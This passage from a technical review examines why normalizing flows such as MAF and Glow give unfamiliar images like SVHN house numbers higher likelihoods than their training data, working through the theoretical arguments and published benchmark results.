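Requiring the data to have a standard distribution doesn't help. Le Lan and Dinh prove that, in two or more dimensions, for any two points there is a continuous invertible map that swaps their densities but leaves the distribution unchanged. So even though a flow converts images to Gaussian noise, the density of that noise is not a trustworthy score. A MAF gives two rankings of the same images, since the density of $u$ depends only on $\sum u_i^2$ while the density of $x$ also includes the volume term. Applying the normal distribution function to each $u_i$ of a perfect MAF would give a third ranking, in which every image ties.

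Le Lan and Dinh also construct an example with coloured pixels. Nearly all the pixels are shades of black, spread evenly over a cube of colour values with sides of length 10. About one in 1,000 is white, from a cube with sides of length 1, and one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey, from another cube of that size. The white pixels are rare but occupy a thousandth of the volume, so their density equals that of the black ones. The dark grey pixels have about a tenth of that density. A density threshold therefore rejects the dark grey pixels, which a viewer would hardly notice, and accepts the white ones, which stand out.

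Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that nobody scrambles pixel values to fool a detector, but cameras and file formats do transform them for other reasons. Image files usually store brightness on a curve, where the stored value $v$ is roughly proportional to the light intensity raised to the power 1/2.2. Converting back to intensity adds $-1.2 \ln v$ to the log-density for each value, plus a constant. For 32 by 32 colour images, this raises the log-density of an image with every $v$ at 0.1 by about 5,900 nats relative to one with every $v$ at 0.5. The theorem is only about what is possible. Ordinary pixel values might happen to give a good ranking, but someone would have to show that they do.

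### The densest point can be one that never occurs

A standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, has its highest density at the origin, but samples practically never fall near it. The squared distance of a sample from the origin averages 3,072, with a standard deviation of 78. Nearly all samples therefore lie in a thin shell about 55.4 from the origin, where the log-density is about 1,536 nats lower than at the origin.

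Samples rarely fall near the origin, despite the higher density there, because the region has so little volume. Moving from the shell to half its distance from the origin raises the log-density by 1,152 nats, but halving the radius of a 3,072-dimensional ball divides its volume by $2^{3072}$, which lowers the log-volume by 2,129 nats. Probability is density times volume, so the chance of a sample falling that close to the origin is roughly $e^{-977}$, or $10^{-424}$.

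Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, conjectured that likelihood inversion is the same phenomenon. Their argument uses the typical set, the region where nearly all samples fall. For a single image, they define it by

$$\left| -\ln p(x) - H \right| \le \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small margin and $H$ is the entropy, the average of $-\ln p(x)$ over the distribution. For the Gaussian, the left-hand side is $\tfrac12\left|3072 - \lVert x\rVert^2\right|$, which is 0 in the middle of the shell and 1,536 at the origin. If the Gaussian is centred on a plain grey image, its samples all look like static and never like plain grey.

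They point to a parallel in trained models. In their 2018 work, an all-black image had the highest density of any input they tried on a FashionMNIST model, and the model never generated one. (Choi and colleagues had considered typicality earlier and decided it was not a crucial factor.)

The theorem that typical sets hold nearly all the probability applies to long sequences of independent draws. Nalisnick and colleagues extend it to one image by treating the log-density as a sum over many dimensions. This extension holds for a Gaussian with independent coordinates, but neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent, so the log-densities of real images could vary much more than the Gaussian's.

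An image with a typical density is not necessarily typical, either. *StressDream* (2026), a paper on video models, points out that a typical Gaussian sample matches the expected values of a collection of statistics, of which density is only one. Nalisnick and colleagues acknowledge that a typicality test misses OOD data whose typical set lies inside the model's own, and that this becomes more likely as the model's entropy grows. The test also fails in coordinates that make the data uniform, because every point then has the same density and passes.

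### Simple data can outscore the data a model was trained on

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, apply similar reasoning to whole datasets. The average log-density of data from $P$ is $-\mathrm{KL}(P\|p) - H(P)$, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the same holds for $Q$. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\ln p] - \mathbb{E}_Q[\ln p] = \mathrm{KL}(Q\|p) - \mathrm{KL}(P\|p) + H(Q) - H(P)$$

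The left-hand side should be positive for density to work as a detector. If the flow is perfect, $\mathrm{KL}(P\|p)$ is zero, and the left-hand side is negative whenever the entropy of $P$ exceeds that of $Q$ by more than $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$.

The table shows this calculation for a perfect model of $P = N(0, 1)$, where the second number in each bracket is the variance. All figures are in nats per dimension.

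| $Q$ | $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ | $H(Q) - H(P)$ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $N(0, 0.25)$ | 0.318 | −0.693 | −0.375 |
| $N(1, 0.25)$ | 0.818 | −0.693 | 0.125 |
| $N(0, 4)$ | 0.807 | 0.693 | 1.500 |

Data from $N(0, 0.25)$ cluster around the peak of $P$, so they have higher average log-density under $P$ than data from $P$ itself. Over 3,072 independent dimensions the gap is −1,152 nats, which matches in size the gain from halving the distance to the origin. The entropy difference equals the 2,129 nats of lost volume, and the KL divergence equals the 977 nats in the exponent of the probability. The typical-set and entropy arguments therefore use largely the same arithmetic.

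The average log-densities can differ even when individual images overlap a lot. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality to bound this overlap. If the average gap in favour of $Q$ is $\mu$, and $\sigma^2$ is the sum of the two variances of the log-density, then a random OOD image has a higher density than a random in-distribution image with probability at least $1 - \sigma^2/\mu^2$. In the 3,072-dimensional example, $\mu$ is 1,152 and $\sigma^2$ is 1,632, so the probability is at least 99.8%. Even with a perfect model, the detector would have an AUROC close to zero.

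The argument also explains why the inversion occurs in only one direction. A perfect model of $N(0, 0.25)$ gives its own data a log-density that is on average 1.5 nats per dimension higher than that of data from $N(0, 1)$. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem note that the more complicated dataset in a pair, such as CIFAR-10 when paired with SVHN, consistently scores lower. They infer that it has higher entropy, but they did not measure the entropies, which is hard in so many dimensions.

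*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* adds a lower bound on the gap, and this bound rises as one adds Gaussian noise to the OOD data. In the example with $N(0, 0.25)$, noise with a variance above 0.75 removes the inversion. With a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, adding slight noise to SVHN images raised the AUROC from very low to nearly 1. This result fits the entropy account but is weak evidence for it, because noise makes pixels harder to predict and would lower a flow's density under almost any explanation.

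A more basic difficulty is that the identity is true of every model, good or bad, so it can't show whether a particular flow is accurate. It also assumes that $Q$ produces only images that $P$ could produce, which is the main point in dispute.

### What training leaves open

Real flows are not perfect, and their training objective does not refer to unfamiliar images. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) makes this precise. If a density $p$ has an upper limit, then for any finite set of OOD images and any number $c$, however large, there is another density that equals $p$ at every training image and is at least $c$ at every one of the OOD images. The two densities have the same training loss.

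The proof is short:

1. Draw a ball around each training image, small enough that all the balls together hold at most half the probability. This is possible because $p$ has an upper limit, so small volumes hold little probability.
2. Leave the density inside the balls alone and remove all the probability outside them, which is at least a half.
3. Spread it evenly over tiny neighbourhoods of the OOD images with a total volume of $1/(2c)$. The density there is at least $\tfrac12 \div \tfrac{1}{2c} = c$.

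A density built this way is zero at most held-out images, so its failure would show on a validation set. A smaller change passes that check. One can reduce a density by one millionth of its value everywhere and put the removed probability in neighbourhoods of the OOD images. This lowers the log-density of every image outside the neighbourhoods by a millionth of a nat, and shrinking the neighbourhoods raises the density at the OOD images without limit.

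A flow that assigns a good likelihood to held-out images can still show inversion, giving unfamiliar images higher density than familiar ones. This doesn't make inversion likely, because training by gradient descent limits which densities a neural network produces. Kirichenko and colleagues concluded that the flow's architecture determines which of the many equally good solutions training finds, and they tested this by altering the architecture.

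### A threshold is a guess about unfamiliar images

If someone knew the density $q$ of the OOD images, the best detector would flag the inputs with the highest ratio $q(x)/p(x)$, which catches the largest possible share of OOD inputs at any given false positive rate. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025) state for classifiers in general in *Machine Learning*, a review chapter for particle physicists. If $q$ is uniform, as in Smyth's antenna monitor, the best test is a threshold on $p(x)$ alone. Le Lan and Dinh say that Bishop interpreted his own method the same way.

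Other choices of $q$ can reverse the rule. For $P = N(0, 1)$ and $Q = N(0, 4)$, the log-ratio grows with $x^2$, so flagging low densities is optimal. For $Q = N(0, 0.25)$, the log-ratio is $\ln 2 - 1.5x^2$ per dimension, so the best detector flags the points where the density of $P$ is highest. A perfect flow gives the exact density of $P$, but flagging low densities would then rank inputs in the reverse of the optimal order.

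This also explains what went wrong when the coordinates changed. An OOD distribution that is uniform in $y = x^2$ has density $2x$ in terms of $x$. Putting a threshold on the density of $y$ therefore implicitly assumes that OOD points are more likely to have large values of $x$. A ratio of two densities avoids the problem, since changing the coordinates divides both by the same factor, but it still requires someone to specify $q$.

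Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, proved that any score computed from a single input does no better than chance against some OOD distribution, provided that different inputs can have the same score. They illustrate this with a two-dimensional standard Gaussian. Reflecting its points so that both coordinates have the same sign, or moving each point onto a diagonal line without changing its distance from the origin, gives a different distribution whose points have the same spread of densities under the original Gaussian. A density score has an AUROC of 0.5 on both, even with a perfect model. The typicality test also fails because it depends only on the density.

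### Zhang and colleagues' case for estimation error

Despite that result, Zhang and colleagues defend low density as a sign of the kinds of OOD image that researchers actually test. They argue that the trained model gives house numbers a high density that they don't have under the true CIFAR-10 distribution.

Their argument depends on the support of a distribution, roughly the set of inputs it can produce. They find it reasonable to assume that the supports of CIFAR-10 and SVHN do not overlap, since one would not expect to draw a house number from CIFAR-10 even with infinitely many samples. If so, the true CIFAR-10 density is zero at every house number, a perfect flow would detect all of them, and inversion must be an error. They concede that the assumption is "untestable", so they argue for it mostly by looking for implausible consequences of rejecting it.

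If the supports overlap, no detector can be perfect, but the unavoidable error may be far too small to matter. For example, $N(0, 1)$ and $N(0, 0.25)$ overlap everywhere, yet in 3,072 dimensions their samples' squared distances from the origin average 3,072 and 768, with standard deviations of 78 and 20. Someone who knew both distributions could therefore tell their samples apart essentially every time.

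Overlap also allows a wrong model to detect outliers better than the right one. Zhang and colleagues took a published Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and treated it as the true distribution, so they knew the true density of any image. They then trained a smaller Glow on 40,000 of its samples for only 50 passes. The smaller model fitted worse, at 3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45 for the true one, but it detected CelebA faces with an AUROC of 0.98, against 0.96 for the true density. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the right score is a likelihood ratio rather than $p$ alone, and a wrong model can come closer to that ratio by accident.

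Their criticism of typical sets is better. If a coin that lands heads 75% of the time is tossed 100 times, the single most probable sequence is all heads, yet the typical set excludes it and contains sequences with about 75 heads. Replacing one sequence of 75 heads with the all-heads sequence gives a set that is the same size but more probable, because all heads is $3^{25}$, or about 850 billion, times more probable than any particular sequence with 75 heads. So small size and high probability are not reasons to prefer the typical set to this one. The argument for a typicality test is practical. Rejecting the all-heads sequence causes almost no false alarms, and it helps if OOD data tend to look like that sequence, which is again a guess about $Q$.

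Zhang and colleagues also show that a very small modelling error can make OOD images more probable than in-distribution ones. Suppose the in-distribution data are spread evenly over a million images and the OOD data over 10,000 others. A model that moves 1% of its probability from the million to the 10,000 gives each OOD image a probability of $10^{-6}$ and each in-distribution image slightly less. Its log-likelihood on in-distribution images falls by only about 0.01, from −13.82 to −13.83. With only 100 OOD images, moving 0.01% is enough, and the drop is 0.0001. They suspect that this happens with SVHN and MNIST, because far fewer combinations of pixels make a smooth image than a textured one. The model would almost never generate an OOD image, which agrees with what researchers see.

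In the last experiment, they trained PixelCNN++, an autoregressive model that assigns probabilities to whole-number pixel values, on FashionMNIST with five random seeds. Ordinary training gave an average log-likelihood of −1,550 nats and an AUROC of 0.097 against MNIST. When they also trained the model to lower the likelihood of MNIST images, the AUROC rose to 1.000 and the log-likelihood fell only to −1,562. So this type of model can fit FashionMNIST nearly as well without giving MNIST higher likelihoods, but maximum-likelihood training doesn't find such solutions. However, the retraining required MNIST images, and it doesn't show what the true density of a digit under FashionMNIST is.

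### Is an image that never appears at zero density?

If the supports really are disjoint, Zhang and colleagues can answer the coordinate argument, because an invertible map can reorder positive densities but cannot make a zero density positive. The entropy argument also fails, because $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ becomes infinite. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept this. A perfect flow would then give OOD images an average log-density of minus infinity, and because real flows do not, Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem allow that poor fit may be part of the explanation. The typical-set argument fails too, because it requires the OOD images to lie where $P$ has a high density.

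Le Lan and Dinh reply that even the slightest Gaussian noise on either dataset makes the supports overlap, since the density is then positive everywhere. This is correct, but the density at a house number can still be far too low for inversion in ordinary pixel coordinates. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 on pixels scaled from −1 to 1, and the house number differs from every possible CIFAR-10 image by at least 0.3 (root mean square). The exponent in the Gaussian noise density is then −55,000 or lower at the house number, compared with about −1,500 for a typical noisy CIFAR-10 image.

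A stronger objection is that nobody can tell a zero probability from a very small one. In the Gaussian example, the region where $N(0, 0.25)$ puts its samples has a probability of about $e^{-977}$ under $N(0, 1)$, so a sample from $N(0, 1)$ would never land there, even though the density there is higher. A model's average code length is never below the entropy of the data, and Flow++ reached 3.08 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, so the entropy of CIFAR-10 is at most about 6,560 nats. The entropy of SVHN, in the same units, cannot be negative. A perfect flow could therefore give SVHN the higher average density only if $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ were below 6,560 nats, which requires house-number images to have a total probability above $e^{-6560}$ under the true CIFAR-10 distribution.

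That requirement is very weak. CIFAR-10 contains trucks, and a close-up of the number on a truck's door might meet it. Someone who has never seen a house number in CIFAR-10, and is confident they never will, still has no evidence against a probability that small. Meeting the requirement is not enough to cause inversion, though, so Zhang and colleagues could still be right about these datasets. They have shown that estimation error is sufficient to explain the results, but they have not ruled out the true density as a contributing cause.

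Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, agree that the supports probably don't overlap but reject poor fit as the cause of inversion. They found that a flow can assign higher density to OOD images than to images it generated itself. A flow is by definition a perfect model of its own samples, so inversion can happen with a perfect model of some distribution over images. That distribution may not resemble real photographs closely enough for the result to apply to them. The finding also doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues as much as Kamkari and colleagues suggest, because a model that had misplaced a tiny amount of probability would behave the same way.

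Their own explanation is a geometric version of the same idea, using a mixture of two distant Gaussians in three dimensions. The main Gaussian is wide in two directions, with standard deviation $\sigma$, and thin in the third, with standard deviation $\varepsilon$. The other holds a small share $\delta$ of the probability and is wide in one direction and thin in two, with the same standard deviations. Its peak density is higher than the main Gaussian's whenever $\varepsilon < \sigma\delta$. With $\sigma = 1$, $\delta = 10^{-6}$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-7}$, it holds a millionth of the probability but has ten times the peak density.

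On this account, images that vary in fewer directions can have a high density while holding almost no probability. If images that vary in more directions had such a high density, they would hold a lot of probability and the flow would generate them. Kamkari and colleagues use this to explain why inversion affects only the simpler dataset of a pair. It doesn't explain why a flow raises the density of those particular images. For that they turn to the architecture, as Kirichenko and colleagues do.

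### How often inversion occurs

Duarte and colleagues write that even perfect density estimation "cannot guarantee good anomaly detection performance". Theory can establish only that there is no guarantee, because the same theorems would hold whether flows separated every pair of real image datasets or none.

Predicting how often inversion occurs would require quantities that nobody has for photographs and that are very hard to estimate, such as the entropy of each dataset and the divergence of each from the flow. The right-hand side of the identity that Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use consists of such quantities, but anyone with a trained flow and two sets of test images can compute the left-hand side, which is the difference between two averages.

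## Tests on pairs of image datasets

Researchers train a density model on one dataset, then compare the log-densities it assigns to test images from that dataset and from a second one, using either the averages or the AUROC. The test doesn't use a classifier, so it covers only the first half of the proposal, which is whether density can reveal images from a different dataset.

The in-distribution images must be held out from training, as they must be when setting a threshold. A Glow that Nalisnick and colleagues (2018) trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 3.386 bits per dimension on its training images and 3.464 on test images, a difference of about 166 nats per image. Using training images in the test would therefore overstate the detector's performance. *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks through Hierarchies of Distributions and Features* (Schirrmeister, Zhou and colleagues,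 2020) reports that Serrà and colleagues used training images for an earlier set of published AUROCs, and that the choice between training and test images can change an AUROC substantially.

### Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST

Nalisnick and colleagues used a Glow model small enough for a single graphics processor, but it fitted CIFAR-10 nearly as well as the original Glow (3.46 bits per dimension against 3.35, where lower means a higher density). The table gives their averages in the same unit.

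| Images scored | Glow trained on CIFAR-10 | Glow trained on FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Test images from the same dataset | 3.464 | 2.958 |
| Test images from SVHN (left) or MNIST (right) | 2.389 | 1.833 |
| A constant image, mid-grey (left) or black (right) | 0.589 | 0.339 |
| Random pixel values | 15.773 | 8.686 |

A model trained on CIFAR-10 assigns images of house numbers an average log-density about 2,290 nats higher than that of CIFAR-10 test images. A model trained on FashionMNIST assigns MNIST digits an average log-density about 610 nats higher than that of FashionMNIST images. Histograms showed that the log-densities of nearly the whole OOD dataset had shifted upwards, so a few extreme images can't explain the averages.

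The same flow assigns random pixels a log-density about 26,000 nats below that of CIFAR-10 test images, so a density threshold does work on the kind of novelty that Smyth's flat distribution describes. Flagging high densities instead of low ones would not solve the problem, because it would catch house numbers but miss random pixels.

A Glow trained on SVHN scored 2.057 bits per dimension on SVHN test images, about 700 nats per image better than the Glow trained on CIFAR-10. But SVHN's house numbers are so much easier to predict than CIFAR-10 photographs that the CIFAR-10 model still assigned them higher likelihoods.

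Nalisnick and colleagues found the same inversion with a Glow trained on CelebA, which gave higher densities to SVHN than to CelebA's faces. A Glow trained on ImageNet gave higher densities to SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than to ImageNet, though the difference was large only for SVHN and modest for the other two. The problem disappeared when they swapped the training and test datasets. A Glow trained on SVHN gave lower densities to CIFAR-10 than to SVHN, and one trained on MNIST gave lower densities to FashionMNIST than to MNIST.

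Models other than Glow also show the inversion. Nalisnick and colleagues saw it with RealNVP. On both main pairs, they also saw it with PixelCNN, which is an autoregressive model, and with a variational autoencoder, which only approximates the density. For Glow on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the inversion was present throughout training, so stopping earlier would not have prevented it. Choi and Jang independently found the inversion for Glow on that pair in 2018.

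### Repeats with RealNVP and ResFlow

Kirichenko and colleagues trained RealNVP on several datasets of colour images and found that SVHN received the highest density whichever dataset they trained on. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* reports the most recent rerun, with AUROCs for ResFlow on five pairs in both directions. These are the results for the plain log-density.

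| Pair | Trained on the first, second is OOD | Trained on the second, first is OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and SVHN | 0.026 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-100 and SVHN | 0.028 | 0.995 |
| CelebA and SVHN | 0.016 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-10 and CelebA | 0.635 | 0.582 |
| FashionMNIST and MNIST | 0.880 | 0.979 |

All three AUROCs below 0.5 come from tests with SVHN as the OOD dataset. The paper lists FashionMNIST against MNIST as a well-known failure, yet ResFlow does fairly well on it. Schirrmeister and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.15 for a standard Glow on the same pair.

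Image preparation could explain part of that disagreement. For the ResFlow tests, the experimenters enlarged the greyscale images to 32 by 32 pixels and copied the single channel three times, so the flow modelled rather different data from plain 28 by 28 images. Whatever the cause, the SVHN result is robust across models, unlike the MNIST result.

None of the five pairs consists of similar datasets, such as CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Raw density would probably separate such pairs poorly. Schirrmeister and colleagues trained a Glow on a million images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a varied collection of small photographs, and it averaged 3.41 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10. A Glow trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 averaged 3.40. The difference is only about 21 nats per image, so training on the more varied collection barely changed the average log-density of CIFAR-10 images.

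### MAF on the same two pairs

These results are all for relatives of MAF or other kinds of model. Just and Ghosal (2019) tested MAF directly in *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!*, training a five-layer and a ten-layer MAF on raw pixels. Both used small dense networks, in which each unit connects to every unit in the previous layer except where the MAF masks out the connection.

They compared the MAFs with two other models. The block neural autoregressive flow (BNAF), which De Cao, Aziz and Titov introduced in 2019, keeps MAF's triangular Jacobian but replaces the shift and scale with a neural network that transforms each variable. The network must be monotonic in that variable so that the transformation is invertible. This is more flexible but takes far more memory. Just (2020), in *Granular Learning with Deep Generative Models using Highly Contaminated Data*, explains that even a CIFAR-10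 image is too large for a BNAF on a typical graphics processor unless the number of dimensions is reduced first.

The other model is a single Gaussian with a full covariance matrix, which for CIFAR-10 has about 4.7 million distinct entries. It needs no gradient descent, since the mean and covariance of the training images determine it.

| Model | AUROC, FashionMNIST vs MNIST | AUROC, CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | Average log-density on CIFAR-10 (nats) |
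|---|---|---|---|
| MAF, 5 layers | 0.918 | 1.0 | 2,088 |
| MAF, 10 layers | 0.735 | 1.0 | 4,776 |
| BNAF | 0.5 | – | – |
| Full-covariance Gaussian | 0.865 | 1.0 | 5,060 |

On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, both MAFs separate the datasets perfectly, while Glow fails almost completely. The Gaussian also separates them perfectly and takes only a few lines of code to fit, so this pair gives no reason to prefer a MAF. On FashionMNIST against MNIST, the five-layer MAF does better than the Gaussian, the ten-layer MAF does worse, and the BNAF does no better than chance.

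The Gaussian's success looks odd at first, because Nalisnick and colleagues measured lower pixel variances in SVHN than in CIFAR-10, with similar means. One might expect a Gaussian fitted to CIFAR-10 to place house numbers nearer its peak. The formula shows how it could do otherwise. If $y_k$ is the image's deviation from the mean along the $k$-th eigenvector of the covariance matrix, and $\lambda_k$ is the variance of the training images in that direction, then

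$$\ln p(x) = \text{constant} - \frac12 \sum_{k=1}^{D} \frac{y_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

The constant includes the volume term, which is the same for every image. A deviation of 0.1 lowers the log density by 0.005 nats in a direction where the training images have a standard deviation of 1, but by 50 nats where their standard deviation is 0.01. Images of house numbers could therefore vary less than CIFAR-10 images overall and still get a low density, if they vary more in the directions where CIFAR-10 images hardly vary.

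Just also recalls that in the FashionMNIST experiments, MNIST 1s received higher densities than the other digits, which he attributes to their resemblance to trousers. Their simplicity could also explain this, since a 1 has few bright pixels and a Glow model trained on FashionMNIST assigns a very high density to a completely black image.

### Rotating the pixels and dropping components

Just and Ghosal then trained the models on each image's coordinates $y_k$ along the eigenvectors of the training images' covariance matrix, instead of on its pixel values. For an image with only two neighbouring pixels of equal variance, these coordinates would be $(x_1 + x_2)/\sqrt2$, which is large when both are bright, and $(x_1 - x_2)/\sqrt2$, which is usually small because neighbours tend to match. The coordinates are uncorrelated and keep all the information in the pixel values.

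A change of this kind is a rotation (possibly with a reflection), so its Jacobian determinant is 1 or −1, and neither the true density of an image nor the Gaussian's density changes. But a MAF predicts each coordinate from the earlier ones, so a new basis changes the predictions it has to learn. The five-layer MAF's AUROC on FashionMNIST against MNIST fell from 0.918 to 0.843, just below the Gaussian's, while the ten-layer MAF and the BNAF both improved.

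These results bear on the dispute over whether inversion comes from the true density or from errors in the model. Neither a rotation nor adding five layers to a MAF can alter the true density, yet both changed the AUROC noticeably. Estimation error must therefore explain at least some of what these models get right or wrong on this pair. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues, though only for small MAFs and one pair of greyscale datasets.

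Principal component analysis (PCA) also discards the directions with the least variance. Just and Ghosal kept 100 of the 784 components for FashionMNIST and 2,500 of 3,072 for CIFAR-10. Two images that differ only in the discarded directions then have the same density. Just reports that linear reduction gave a net gain in anomaly detection, which he attributes to easier optimisation. Discarding these directions could easily have made detection worse, because by the Gaussian formula above, they are the ones in which a small deviation lowers the density most. For the MAFs on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, AUROC could not improve because it was already 1.0.

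### How the AUROC was scored

The AUROCs can make a density model look like a better detector than it is, because Just and Ghosal fed the log-density to a logistic regression instead of using it directly as the detector's score. Logistic regression is a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples, so it can learn that the OOD images are those with *high* density. A model with a fully inverted density would then look like an excellent detector. For example, ResFlow's AUROC of 0.026 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN would become about 0.974. A deployed detector would not have labelled OOD examples from which to learn this reversal.

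Only the average log-densities show which dataset received higher densities. In Just and Ghosal's baseline table, the BNAF averaged 1,906 nats on FashionMNIST and 1,943 on MNIST, which contradicts their statement that their models do not show inversion. The difference of 37 nats is small, and the AUROC of 0.5 suggests that the two sets of densities overlapped almost entirely, so this failure is much milder than Glow's. The contradiction does not extend to the MAFs, so their high AUROCs appear to reflect densities in the right order.

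Perfect scores from three different models are also a little suspicious. They could mean that dense models avoid Glow's failure on SVHN, or they could come from a difference in how the experimenters prepared the two datasets, which a separate implementation would probably expose. The paper is a preprint and uses one OOD dataset for each training dataset. A limited search of the literature up to December 2026 found no independent rerun of its MAF tests.

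An experiment by Schirrmeister and colleagues with a dense version of Glow comes closest to a check. They flattened the image at each of Glow's three scales and replaced the convolutions, which apply the same small filter across the image, with fully connected layers. On FashionMNIST against MNIST, the dense Glow had an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.15 for the convolutional one. They argue that convolutional networks learn much the same low-level features from any dataset of natural images.

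The two Glows also differed in other ways. Schirrmeister and colleagues cut the number of steps per scale from 32 to 8 and left the large linear projections at their random starting values because training them was unstable. Dense layers alone can't explain a high score, since the BNAF is also dense and scored 0.5 on the same pair. Still, the score of 0.81 for one dense coupling flow makes 0.918 for a dense MAF more plausible.

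### Better fit does not mean better detection

The five-layer MAF that separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN perfectly was a poor model of CIFAR-10. Its average log-density was almost 3,000 nats below the Gaussian's. Just and Ghosal appear to have scaled the pixels from −1 to 1, in which case the five-layer MAF scored about 6.0 bits per dimension, the ten-layer MAF 4.8 and the Gaussian 4.6. (The last figure is a useful check on the scale, since Papamakarios and colleagues reported 4.63 for their own Gaussian.)

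The five-layer MAF of Papamakarios and colleagues reached 4.36, about 3,500 nats per image better than Just and Ghosal's. Papamakarios and colleagues used validation images to choose between networks with one or two hidden layers of 1,024 or 2,048 units. Even their single MADE layer, at 5.67, fitted CIFAR-10 better than Just and Ghosal's five-layer MAF. The perfect AUROC therefore came from MAFs that fitted badly, and nobody seems to have tested the better-fitting ones against SVHN.

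Other comparisons also show no link between fit and detection. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the three models at 6.0, 4.8 and 4.6 bits per dimension all separated the datasets, while Glow, which fit better at 3.46, ranked them in the wrong order. On FashionMNIST against MNIST, Schirrmeister and colleagues' dense Glow detected digits far better than the convolutional one despite a much worse fit, 4.8 bits per dimension against 2.9. Adding layers to the MAF also made detection on that pair worse.

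These comparisons suggest that the likelihood of held-out images is no guide to choosing a detector. The model with the best likelihood in Just and Ghosal's CIFAR-10 results is the Gaussian, and in a wider set of models it is Glow, which fails as a detector. The comparisons don't show that a good fit causes inversion, because the models differ in architecture as well as in fit, and most of the evidence comes from two pairs of datasets. ResFlow and Glow also give very different results on MNIST.

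In his 2020 paper, Just left out the log-likelihoods because of their "known lack of correlation with anomaly detection performance". He applied MAF to photographs of harvested corn, in which the anomalies are leaves, cob pieces and broken kernels. He trained a five-layer MAF with 100 hidden units on small patches from 477 photographs, most of them showing some of these defects. One version used all 363 pixel values of an 11 by 11 colour patch from a shrunken photograph. Another reduced the 6,348 values of a full-resolution patch to 100 components.

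Sliding the crop across a photograph gives a map of log-density. On 336 photographs from a different year, the low-density areas mostly matched the visible defects, although the map only partly marked one large brown leaf. MAF and BNAF gave similar maps. But Just had no labels and judged the maps by eye, so there is no AUROC to compare with the others. He also selected models partly by looking at the results.

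The corn test is closer to a practical use than the house-number test, but it measures a different ability. The defects are unusual patches within familiar scenes, and the training data already contained many of them, so the test gives little evidence about detecting whole images from a different source. The obvious missing experiment for that task is to train a TarFlow, which has autoregressive layers and also fits photographs well, on CIFAR-10 and score it on SVHN. This would show whether the MAFs' good results came from the autoregressive design or from fitting the images poorly.

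## Experiments that change the flow or the image

MAF and Glow differ in so many ways that comparing their AUROCs can't show which difference matters. Some researchers have instead changed one part of a flow and retrained it, or kept the flow fixed and made controlled changes to the images. Most of them worked with coupling flows, so their results are only indirect evidence about MAF.

### Holding the volume term constant

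A flow's log-density is the sum of the volume term and a latent term, the log-density of the noise that the image maps to. In 2018 Nalisnick and colleagues computed the two terms separately for a Glow trained on CIFAR-10. SVHN house numbers had slightly lower latent terms than CIFAR-10 images, as one would hope, but their volume terms were so much higher that their total log-density was higher too.

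The volume term was also suspect because training rewards a large Jacobian determinant, and therefore sensitivity to small changes in the pixels, which researchers have long penalised in other neural networks. Nalisnick and colleagues therefore retrained Glow with coupling layers that only shift values, as in NICE, and kept the 1 × 1 convolutions. The volume term of this constant-volume Glow is the same for every image, so it can't affect the ranking, but SVHN still received higher densities than CIFAR-10.

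Inversion therefore doesn't require a volume term that varies between images. Nalisnick and colleagues also tested two milder changes, and neither removed it. The first, used in the published code for the original Glow, passes each scale factor through a sigmoid so that coupling layers can only shrink volumes. The second averages the densities of five Glows trained from different starting weights. Averaging hardly changed the gap between the datasets, so the inversion is probably not a fluke of one training run.

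### Contrast and the second-order approximation

The constant-volume Glow is simple enough for some algebra. Nalisnick and colleagues approximated the log-density around a point $x_0$ by its slope and curvature there. If $Q$ is the OOD distribution, $P$ is the training distribution and both have their mean at $x_0$, the slope drops out and

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ln p] - \mathbb{E}_P[\ln p] \approx \tfrac12 \operatorname{Tr}\!\left\{\nabla^2 \ln p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_Q - \Sigma_P)\right\}$$

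where $\Sigma_Q$ and $\Sigma_P$ are the covariance matrices of the pixels. The log-density curves downwards around a peak, so data that vary less than the training data lose less density on average. The assumption of equal means is rough but not unreasonable for these datasets, since the average value of a pixel in SVHN is never more than 38 levels from its average in CIFAR-10.

For the constant-volume Glow with standard Gaussian noise, the formula reduces to

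$$\tfrac12\left(12.3\,\alpha_1^2 + 6.5\,\alpha_2^2 + 14.5\,\alpha_3^2\right)$$

The three numbers are the amounts by which CIFAR-10's pixel variances exceed SVHN's in the red, green and blue channels, summed over all positions, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1. The $\alpha_c$ depend on the weights of the convolutions and are not the $\alpha_i$ of a MAF. Their squares can't be negative, so the approximation gives SVHN the higher likelihood whatever the weights are. Nalisnick and colleagues conclude that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same mean and a smaller variance.

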